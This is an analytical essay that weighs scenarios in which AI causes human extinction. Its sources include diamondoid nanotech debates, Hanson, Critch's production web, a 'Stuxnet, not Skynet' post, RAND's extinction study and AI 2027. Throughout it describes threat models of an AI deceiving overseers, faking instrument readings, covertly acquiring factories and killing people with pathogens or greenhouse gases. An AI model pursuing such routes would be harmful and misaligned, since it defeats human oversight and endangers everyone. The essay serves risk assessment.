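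This comparison understates how strong living matter is. A chain of strong bonds runs the length of every protein, and the weak forces mainly hold the folds in place. The looseness is also useful because many proteins work by changing shape, a flexibility that stiff diamond-like machines would lack.

Cells prove that self-copying machines can live on very little, but not that anyone can build a general factory to order. Ribosomes have existed for billions of years and have never produced a computer chip. The supplement praises the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 predictions about miniature computers, but acknowledges that physical possibility doesn't prove engineers will succeed.

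### Ten months with a diamond surface

People have tried to build something like the machines Yudkowsky describes. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, recounts the effort. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but it refers to real research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aims to build strong, diamond-like structures by pressing molecules into position with a tiny tool. A small collaboration began working on this in the early 2000s. It planned to work out the basic steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

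Nearly all of its work was theory. One paper simulated a tool placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small can't grip and release atoms, so it has to bond to them and then break away, and it tended to pull the atoms off with it. The better of two designs failed four times out of five. Neighbouring tools could also fuse together. In a later simulation, the better design worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

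Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. They spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of its surface. Without clear images they couldn't have told whether they had placed an atom there, so they moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and had more success. Moriarty told titotal that the world is "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and titotal guessed that such nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the 2023 rate of research, if they ever came. The review also cites Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

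Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied under the review that the speed of human research was irrelevant, and asked whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology in a few years. He gave diamond-like machines only about a 5 percent chance, but gave an extremely powerful nanofactory of some kind roughly 50 percent, which he called a wild guess. Yudkowsky also commented that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry about how to assemble diamond.

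Little remains of the diamond part of the argument, but its defenders think this hardly matters. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the review debated this with an analogy. In one side's version, Alice keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, until an engineer shows that the boilers are fine. If she then says the ship will hit a sandbar instead, she may be right, but her listeners should trust the prediction somewhat less. The other side replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and the boilers were only one thing a saboteur might use.

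That answer is fair if the saboteur is clever enough, but it can't be a complete defence. Alice chose the boilers as her clearest example, so if they fail, her other examples are probably weaker than she thought. Nintil makes a related objection to the idea that we can foresee that a superior mind would win, but not how. Somebody in the tenth century couldn't have imagined air conditioning because they didn't know the relevant physics. We know much more physics, so we should be able to foresee the main steps of an AI's plan even if the details surprise us.

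The failed diamond experiments are weak evidence about what is possible in the long run, but much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's one-week timeline. A plan that has to work within days can't include a step that specialists failed at for reasons no theorist had predicted.

### Hanson on factories and secrecy

Hanson had raised a different doubt fifteen years earlier, about where things get made. Hanson (2008), in *Whither Manufacturing?*, argued against the picture of a household machine that makes anything from a few cartridges. Big plants are often cheaper. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows more like its surface area, so that

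cost ∝ output^(2/3)

A plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much, and each unit costs half as much to make. Small local plants have advantages such as variety and quick delivery, but there is no general law that production becomes more local. Manufacturers also depend on skilled people and often don't know how they achieve their quality.

In the discussion that followed, Hanson told Yudkowsky that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to build the equipment for a takeover without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with good social skills could invent a cover story or pay a bribe, and that laboratories routinely order molecules from outside firms. Hanson doubted that anyone could conquer the world with a handful of proteins bought by mail. Yudkowsky asked why he doubted it, since ribosomes are fairly general factories that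 can copy themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed an extremely intelligent week-old machine that had had no other visible effect on the world, yet somehow knew how to build a tiny industry more powerful than everyone else's.

They were discussing purchases of two different sizes. Yudkowsky is right that a few orders are easy to hide among the millions that firms fill. But a chip plant or a robot industry would have suppliers, neighbours and tax inspectors who all knew that it existed, though they might not know who was behind it. The argument therefore depends on whether a few small orders can grow into an industry without further purchases, which in turn depends on whether the self-copying machines would work.

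Hanson's point about skilled labor is weaker here than it looks, because he doubted that fully automated manufacturing was feasible "in the absence of full AI", and Yudkowsky assumes full AI.

In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) went further, grouping nanotechnology and human-level AI with space colonies as dreams of places that barely depend on the rest of the world. He argued that the worldwide division of labor has made people rich, and he doubted that we would give it up any time soon. That is a good reason to expect AI companies to keep buying parts from everywhere, which supports the survival requirement. But the argument depends on the profit motive, and an AI rebuilding after everyone's death wouldn't need to make money.

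### How far thinking can replace experiments

Titotal's main objection to Kokotajlo was that laboratory work would slow an AI down. An AI that relied on people to do its experiments would have to work at their pace. Replacing them would require an automated laboratory, which would also take people to build, and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought building one might take a year or two if the AIs had an obedient country working for them, and that people who merely followed instructions wouldn't have to slow the work down much. Titotal doubted that a whole country would keep the secret. But Kokotajlo was no longer defending a secret project by then, so his scenario had become quite different from Yudkowsky's, which takes a week.

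Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. Another page of their book's supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only two and a half times faster.

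The same sum works for titotal's sixty years. Let *f* be the share of that time that goes on experiments, *k* the factor by which AI speeds up thinking, and *e* the factor by which it speeds up experiments. The total is then

60 × ((1 − *f*) / *k* + *f* / *e*) years

With the supplement's figure of 10,000 for *k*, the thinking takes almost no time. If half the work is experiments and they go no faster than before, the project still takes thirty years. If the AI can run them ten times faster, it takes three years, and at a hundred times faster, about four months. Even at that speed, the project would fit into Yudkowsky's week only if experiments made up no more than a few percent of the work. Sixty years is a guess, so these results are rough, but they show that the project's length depends almost entirely on *f* and *e* rather than on how fast the AI thinks.

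The supplement argues that intelligence improves both. A clever designer can find the answer in old data and skip the test, or run many quick, unreliable tests side by side instead of one slow, careful one. Sometimes it can build a device that will work whichever theory turns out to be true. When trials are expensive, as with space probes, engineers put much more effort into getting the design right before launch than software developers do.

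Its historical examples are less convincing. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, but somebody had to develop that equipment first. The other example is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers tested during an eclipse in 1919. The supplement argues that careful thinkers could see it was right before the test, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But astronomers had already measured that orbit, and nobody has comparable measurements of working nanofactories.

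*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that most of what an AI would have to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it couldn't learn it by running unrelated experiments as a cover. The essay concludes that an operator who wanted to delay this step could probably do so for years with a little help from the rest of the world, though it doesn't claim that an AI could never build nanomachines.

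An AI could not get the missing data from simulation alone. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms at this scale, so in principle an AI could compute what any machine would do, but exact solutions are feasible only for tiny systems. According to titotal, the usual approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and still be wrong. The errors are a bigger problem than the delay, because an AI could wait weeks, but it could find out which approximations fail only by comparing them with experiments.

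Titotal was also writing in 2023, when AI mostly helped with coding and paperwork in that kind of research, and "the current rate" has changed since. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If laboratory work sped up that much as well as desk work, sixty years of work would easily fit into that time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes working through such questions one technology at a time, by assuming a number of AI workers with a given speed and physical equipment and estimating how long the job would take them. It adds that almost nobody is doing this. Until someone does, Kokotajlo's 50 percent and titotal's sixty years are both intuitions.

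### Putting the routes together

An AI could combine these routes. It could pay people to prepare a small solar-powered refuge with a few robots, of the kind described earlier, and use a self-replicating biological agent to kill everyone. The biological agent would have to meet the reach requirement, and the robots would have to meet the survival requirement.

Acting through hired people, networks and biology would require a pathogen that leaves no survivors, which may not be possible, and robots that can keep themselves and the AI running for years, which nobody has yet demonstrated. It would not require diamond machines or a robot factory.

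## The argument that people would build the machines themselves

To outlive people, an AI would need robots that can repair power lines, data centers and each other. Mining companies, electric utilities and armies would like to own the same robots for their own reasons. If they buy them and run them openly, the AI doesn't need a hidden refuge or a cover story. People who make this argument can accept that extinction takes a great deal of physical-world capability, but they expect AI to have it eventually.

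### From the first robot to the last essential job

The process would begin with ordinary purchases. A warehouse buys robots because they cost less per hour than its staff, and its competitors have to do the same or charge more. The robot makers spend the income on developing better robots, which mines and power stations then find worth buying.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would keep automating. A company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing, while a skilled worker takes years to train. Governments impose minimum wages, safety rules and income taxes on human labor, but so far impose little of the kind on AI. People also stop learning a trade once they expect machines to take it over, which makes its workers scarce and gives firms another reason to automate. This last effect would make automation hard to reverse. If nobody has trained as a furnace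 technician for twenty years, much of the tacit knowledge is gone, and a government can't restore it just by ordering people back to work.

Armies have their own reasons to automate. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, drones spare soldiers' lives and cost less than pilots, so governments buy millions of them. Robots also let each country mine, farm and manufacture at home. Countries then trade less, so they have less to lose from a war, and they prepare for one by automating further.

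None of this meets the survival requirement until robots can do every essential job. Suppose that running the AI production stack takes a thousand kinds of job and robots can do 990 of them. The industry would look almost fully automated, but it would still break down if everyone died. Companies might leave the other ten jobs to people for a long time, because designing a special robot for a job that employs three hundred people worldwide would cost more than it saved. An army might pay for one anyway. Otherwise the argument depends on general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks, including ones they weren't designed for. A robot that already stacks shelves and changes pumps could learn a rare job at little extra cost.

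### Why the economy might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that today's economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and around 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labor for more than a century. Companies provide food and housing because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does that work, people stop earning wages, and over time companies lose much of their reason to produce what people want.

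Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then rely for that income on a state that needed them less and less.

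One objection is that people would notice and resist by voting, striking or fighting. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a revolution often succeeds because soldiers refuse to shoot, so automated factories and security forces weaken both. But workers would probably gain leverage before they lost it. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while people still do jobs that machines can't, and collapse before automation is complete. Leverage would probably change in a similar way. If only ten essential jobs were left, the people doing them could halt the whole economy, but they would have to act while earning more than ever, and on behalf of everyone who had already lost a job.

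Votes don't depend on labor in the same way. The paper responds that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write and even explain laws, and while the state's income no longer came from voters. The comparison with oil states supports only part of this. Some of them are repressive, but most feed their citizens, and Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because it would be global and permanent, and because people need substantial resources to live well. Their paper devotes far more space to how people would lose influence than to how the last of them would die. One of its comparisons is with cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed even though they have no say. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, goes further and says humans would be unlikely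 to survive the process for long, even if developers made AI do what its users want.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows the missing step in a flowchart, in which AI takes over paid jobs and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. That is a route to mass death, but *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes accounts like these for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their place. If workers went hungry before robots could replace them, mines and chip plants would close and automation would stop. Hunger could therefore lead to extinction only if machines had already taken over every essential job.

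### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes in more detail how people would die. He first told the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a catalogue of large-scale risks from AI, retells it with an analysis.

Software firms sell an assistant that helps managers run their companies, and it works so well that managers let it take over their own jobs. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any work more cheaply than people. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance, and life improves in almost every country because goods become cheap. Firms that insist on keeping human workers can't match the prices and go out of business.

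The automated firms find it quickest to deal with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing come to supply everything the others need. Critch calls this closed loop a production web. The firms still sell cheap goods to people but no longer need to. They pursue a blend of profit, size and market share, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and other things people can't live without.

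No single firm or AI in the story plans any of this, and the order of events hardly matters. In one version managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going even if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. He therefore thinks fixing or switching off one company's AI would not stop the process.

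One commenter on the 2021 essay objects that businesses are less efficient than the story implies. Large firms can stay wasteful for years, and customers may refuse to deal with machines. This is a good reason to expect the web to form slowly, but a weaker reason to think it will never form, because the loop needs only half a dozen industries, most of which sell to other businesses rather than to the public.

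Everyone could also see it happening, and people have stopped dangerous industries before, as Critch and Krueger (2020) acknowledge in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. Other industries have been much harder to regulate. Critch and Russell mention that oil companies have interfered with regulation in many places, and that the tobacco industry did the same for many years. They think an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly, and perhaps much faster. In their story, even a successful shutdown of the production web brings decades of hardship and possibly famine, because people have come to rely on it for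 food. Stopping it early would cause much less hardship, but at that stage voters would mainly see falling prices.

A harder problem with the story is that if each firm's AI obeys its owners, and the owners want to stay alive, they should tell it to leave the farmland alone. Critch answered in 2021 that boards that stop to check each decision lose to competitors that don't. This explains why owners would lose track of details better than it explains why all of them would stay passive while their own food ran out.

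### People who would let it happen

Critch later gave a different answer in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He predicts that 1 to 10 percent of people will knowingly accept a machine economy that leads to human extinction, and that this minority will grow more powerful as the process goes on. He calls their attitude successionism. Some of them regard AI systems as humanity's children, some think humanity deserves to end, and others care only about their own goals and expect to die anyway. AI that obeys its users does not protect against extinction if the users hold these views.

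He divides industry in two. The machine economy contains whatever makes and maintains machines, such as mining, construction and freight. The human economy contains what serves only people, such as health care, farming and education. Extinction follows if the machine economy grows while the human economy withers.

Critch puts the chance of extinction through this process at 50 percent, on top of a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and die as a result. He expects most of the 50 percent risk to be decided between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after that. He shows no calculation for these numbers. His evidence that successionism is common comes from talking to hundreds of colleagues. He estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, are comfortable with causing human extinction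 for the sake of other goals. But people say things in conversation that they wouldn't act on, and AI developers are an unusual group. Even if he is right about them, the other 90 percent or more would have to fail to stop them for years, while their own food supplies shrank.

### The unintentional omnicide story

In their story of unintentional omnicide, Critch and Tsimerman try to show how extinction could happen even if nobody wants or accepts it at the start. In the story, language models handle business correspondence in many industries by 2026. From 2027, humanoid robots do laundry and deliveries, and soon they make up about 2 percent of the figures on big-city streets. Many owners come to think of their robots as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people are arguing about whether robots are slaves, and more and more jurisdictions grant them legal rights. AI advisers become so good at politics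 that candidates promise to rubber-stamp their advice, and some countries let AI systems run for office.

In the same story, fleets of unionized robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon produce and consume most of the world's goods, and people become a minority of both customers and voters. People therefore have no leverage to stop the conversion of farmland to solar panels at the end of the story, though they protest. Those who turn to violence are killed "as pests", and most of the rest starve or die of pollution that doesn't affect machines.

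The dates are illustrative, and four years from office software to a robot electorate is extremely fast. The scenario depends most on people giving up their exclusive right to vote and own property because they feel sorry for the robots. While people keep that right, a parliament can protect farmland with an ordinary law. Some might give it up, but a country can ban cruelty to robots without letting robot makers create new voters.

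### How industry could kill as a by-product

All these stories end with machines changing the planet until people can't live on it. Critch and Krueger call the reasoning behind this the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill us, and an AI that unstoppably transformed the planet would probably produce one of them unless somebody took care to prevent it. They compare the result to an arbitrarily chosen planet, where people almost certainly couldn't survive.

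Industry would start from an Earth that suits humans and change it gradually, so an arbitrary planet is a misleading comparison for the early stages.

Industrial growth would put food at risk first, because solar farms could displace crops. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts. A large solar farm yields around 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so meeting that demand would take about two million square kilometres. The world has roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland. If industry used about eight times as much energy as the world does now, the solar farms supplying it could cover every field. There would be little reason to build on cropland first, though, since deserts are sunnier and cheaper, and the Sahara alone covers about nine million square kilometres.

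Endangering people through heat would take a far larger industry. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels add little, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but nuclear power or energy beamed down from space would add heat to what the Earth already absorbs. At a thousand times today's energy use, this waste heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. It would directly warm the planet by around ten degrees Celsius, and extra water vapour in the air would probably double or triple that warming.

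Oxygen, which Critch also mentions, is the least likely to run out. Burning fuel at today's rate would take around thirty thousand years to use up the atmosphere's oxygen, and the fuel would be gone long before then.

These differences affect who dies. If farming ended, people in cities would starve, but people who fish, herd or hunt far from industry could survive as long as their land and water stayed usable. Extreme heat, or poisons that spread through air and sea, would reach them too. By-products could therefore meet the reach requirement, but only if industry kept growing long after it had stopped feeding most people and nobody in control made even a small sacrifice to spare the survivors.

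### "Stuxnet, not Skynet"

A 2023 forum post, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, considers a case in which people automate willingly and the AI does want to kill them. Skynet is the machine enemy in the Terminator films, and Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The post argues that an AI's victory would look more like Stuxnet's attack, rather boring and hidden behind normal readings.

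In its scenario, an AI adviser secretly gains control of the leading AI companies and feeds them a steady supply of inventions. It persuades one company to build helpful robots and drones. Many people support the robots because they make money, and within a few years China, Russia and the United States all rely on them for their economies and armies. The AI may start a war to keep these countries automating. By the end, it controls the instruments people use to check on it.

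The post says that at this point "the hard part of killing humanity" is automating the economy. This is the survival requirement again, but here the AI gets people to meet it, and most of the work needs no deception because the robots really are useful. One commenter adds that the AI could skip automating industries that serve only people, as in the secret robot economy above.

The post gives much less detail on how AI would kill everyone once the economy is ready. It lists drones, viruses and household robots as possible means, and relies on the general idea that a far more capable side wins. Its main comparison is with chimpanzees, about 80 percent of which people have killed in a century, mostly by destroying their habitat, even though killing chimpanzees is illegal. This shows how a stronger species can devastate a weaker one without trying. But a fifth of the chimpanzees are still alive,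 partly because laws protect them. The post also mentions the Aztecs, who lost an empire to the Spanish and whose descendants still live in Mexico.

Another commenter replies that if the AI needs factories, drones and laboratories to kill people, governments should control those and worry less about intelligence itself. Such controls would help against an AI that acted before robots were common, but they would be much harder to impose in the world the post describes, where the dangerous machines are the ones that deliver food and repair the grid.

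### Keeping people in essential posts

Owners might decide to keep people in charge. Econlib (2016) discusses Hanson's book about an economy run by computer copies of human minds. It argues that ordinary humans in such an economy would do little of the work but would own the wealth and remain in control, much as shareholders control a company whose staff vastly outnumber them. The economist Patrick Francois, in *Comment*, expects people to keep jobs at many levels, however productive machines become, because somebody has to manage the relationship between human decision-makers and the machines.

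Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats as a historical counterexample. The aristocrats owned much of the country when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They lost it gradually, and most went on living comfortably, so the example is better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction.

Both defences of human control are mainly about who gives orders. A person who approves a company's budget can keep the company from harming people for as long as its AI obeys. If the AI stops obeying, it loses nothing if that person dies. But if a power station can't run without a particular technician, even a hostile AI has a reason to keep that technician alive. Laws that require a human signature preserve jobs like the budget approver's. To preserve jobs like the technician's, people in every country with a complete supply chain would have to deliberately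 keep robots from doing some physical job, and accept the continuing expense and inconvenience.

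## Scenario studies of how extinction could happen

Some researchers have tested these arguments by working through specific ways an AI might kill everyone. They pick a means of killing, or write a story around one, and trace its effects to see whether anyone would survive.

### The RAND study

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the think tank RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explained the work to general readers in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis, which one good enough scenario would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

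The three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. They counted only complete extinction. They worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls these exercises simulations and war games, but by Vermeer's account the team just reasoned through the scenarios.

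The hypothesis is hard to refute because a scenario can be very worrying without being conclusive, and it is impossible to confirm because no number of failed scenarios proves that none would work. The findings on each danger are therefore more useful than the conclusion about the hypothesis.

### Warheads, disease and heat

The team considered three ways an AI might cause nuclear war. A government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could take control of the systems without permission. None of these led to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. If the warheads were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Qatar. The fires would put less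 ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

This finding applies to existing weapons. An AI with its own mines and factories could make more, but it would already have the physical-world capability that sceptics say it needs.

On disease, Vermeer starts with some arithmetic. If a pathogen killed 99.99 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion, the number of survivors would be

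0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this would be more than a hundred times as many as needed. The disease would have to kill about 99.99996 percent of people to leave only 3,000 alive.

The comparison is too hopeful in one way, because a few thousand people can restore a population much more easily if they already live together. If the survivors were a random one in ten thousand, a city of a million would have about a hundred of them, and most villages of 500 would have none. Many would die in the following months without medicine, electricity or food deliveries, and the rest would have to find each other.

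A disease might never reach some islands and mountain valleys, so the survivors wouldn't be a random sample of people. They would include whole communities that still had their farms and skills.

Vermeer's team reached a similar conclusion. They judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they learned of the outbreak. The AI would have to infect these people or kill them some other way while its own maintainers were dying. The infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted in The Sociable. The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

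Accounts of the report differ on whether this scenario requires robots. According to The Sociable, the AI would need either help from people or generally capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, says the report's scenario requires generally capable robots to be widespread, and objects that an AI could hire people instead. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. People could do laboratory work or fly drones without knowing what the work was for, but an AI could hardly rely on them to hunt down the survivors of a disease that was killing them too. So the AI would probably need robots to complete this scenario, even if it could start without them.

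The team's most alarming result came from the third danger it studied, climate change. Ordinary climate change, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. According to The Sociable, the report calls this "a true extinction threat" that could disprove the team's hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

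The team looked for any scenario that would work and found one that might, though people could in principle carry it out without AI. That result is much less comforting than the article subtitle's claim that "it wouldn't be that easy".

Releasing 300 million tonnes over thirty years would be very hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and investigators later traced much of it to eastern China. This release would average ten million tonnes a year, several hundred times as much. An AI would have to falsify measurements in many countries or stop governments from acting on them. Because the oceans warm slowly, people would also have time to close the factories and try to cool the planet.

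### Four capabilities, two of them physical

From these cases, Vermeer's team drew up four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. A way to keep running once nobody is left to maintain it.
4. Enough skill at persuasion or deception that people help it and don't notice what is happening.

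Controlling physical systems and surviving without human maintainers are physical capabilities. An AI can partly replace them with persuasion as long as there are people to persuade, and it needs no equipment to have an objective.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He includes survival because finishing off humanity would take further action after society had begun to collapse. This reasoning fits the disease scenario well but is less convincing for the greenhouse gases. The Sociable lists only three minimum requirements for that scenario: large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective. Once released, the gases would keep trapping heat for centuries whether or not the AI was still running.

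So the study's own climate scenario is a possible counterexample to the claim that AI can't cause extinction without robots. Chemical workers would run the plants, believing they were making something useful, and the AI could stop working before the last person died. The AI would still need a vast physical industry, but people already own and operate the chemical industry. The counterexample fails if people could find a way to reverse the heating, because the AI would then have to keep running to stop them. The scenario also gives an AI that wants to survive no reason to choose this method.

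Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for weapons and a secret chemical program. But the claim does not rule out extinction as a by-product of unrestrained industrial growth, because the team studied deliberate attacks, not the slow expansion that Critch and others describe.

The four capabilities are also useful as warning signs, though some are much easier to observe than others. An AI's objectives are hard to inspect, but a regulator could count the laboratories and chemical plants where AI can act without a person's approval and find out how long a data center has run with nobody on site. Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems with a capacity for scheming and deception.

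He argues against halting AI development, because people value its benefits highly and the danger is very uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the heat-trapping chemicals, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. Most of these measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person, but they protect only against the dangers on the list.

### When the robots arrive by themselves

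The physical capabilities may not stay scarce. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, could control large numbers of robots. They think somebody could plausibly build a generally capable robot with AGI in the near future. Millions of machines already in homes, streets and warehouses might then be "a software update away" from serving an attacker.

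Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while others block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the United States loses a third of its capacity to handle shipping containers. Robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to repair the damage, so the work takes longer. This would be a national disaster but very far from extinction, partly because hijacked delivery robots can't reach people in places without deliveries.

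Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest building robots for specialized jobs and banning some combinations of mobility, dexterity and onboard computing power. They propose this mainly to limit the damage from hacking, but it would also delay the point at which an AI could survive without people, because single-purpose robots can't improvise the unfamiliar repairs its survival would depend on. However, buyers would usually prefer one robot that can do ten jobs, and the team acknowledges that most such restrictions would harm economic competitiveness.

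### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory's two main objections to the RAND extinction study are that an AI wouldn't have to choose from a list of three methods and that it wouldn't have to begin by killing everyone.

The Observatory describes the study as an attempt by its authors to predict what something much cleverer than them would do. This is a fair objection to treating the three methods as a complete list, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to claim that a superintelligence would find a better one. When a commenter on the post asked for a concrete example, the Observatory's answer was about control and didn't offer a fourth method.

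That answer is stronger. The Observatory calculates that the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. If an AI could make humanity surrender by killing that many people, calculations about killing 99.99 percent would be irrelevant, because the AI could cause extinction later, with no need to hurry.

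But the ratio understates the difficulty of conquest. The Dutch had already fought for five days and lost more than two thousand soldiers, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch government escaped to London and continued the war, and the colonies did not surrender either. An AI seeking control of the world would face nearly two hundred governments.

The occupation that followed is better evidence for the Observatory's main point. The occupiers governed largely through Dutch officials, whose population registers helped them find their victims, and they murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the country. Controlling the country allowed them to kill on a scale that bombing had not. Even so, the killing required many clerks, policemen, train crews and guards, and many thousands of people survived in hiding.

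In the comments under its post, the Observatory replies that an AI in control would be in no hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plans. More time would help it find people in hiding, but it would have to stay in control throughout, and nobody knows how stable its rule would be.

It also suggests that an AI could order one part of the population to kill the rest. A disease or machines would still have to kill those who carried out the order, and machines would have to take over any work they had been doing for the AI. The AI would therefore still need physical-world capability, but control over people would give it time to acquire that capability and a workforce it could force to build it.

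The Observatory suggests that an AI could gain control by manipulating the news and social media until people no longer wanted to resist, or by stealing money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hiring whomever it needed. It acknowledges that this is speculation and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. RAND's figures help judge whether a sudden attack would leave survivors, but they give little reassurance about an AI that takes power and then waits.

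### Stories that run to the end

Two well-known scenarios describe an AI's path from a laboratory to human extinction, and in both the AI relies on people much of the time.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The final version has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which the United States and China keep racing and everyone dies.

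In *AI 2027*, a robot economy starts to grow in 2028. By 2029 only a few niche human industries still have anything to sell to it. Most other people relax or go through the motions of their old jobs, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery. In 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that people are in the way, kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Political institutions are by then "too thoroughly captured" for resistance to matter.

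In this scenario, the AI becomes self-sufficient before it kills anyone on a large scale, which fits an important part of the sceptics' argument. They would object to the speed, because the robot economy goes from its beginnings to no longer needing people in roughly two years. The scenario describes the killing in only a few lines, with drones finding every last survivor.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doubts that the biological attack would work so well. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he calls it "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes" and considers what would happen if both sides had powerful AI. If many people ran capable systems of their own, they could use them to detect and stop diseases, and the attack might fail. Buterin's objection is strongest before the takeover and much weaker afterward, because people would have no AI to defend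 themselves with if Consensus-1 controlled every capable system.

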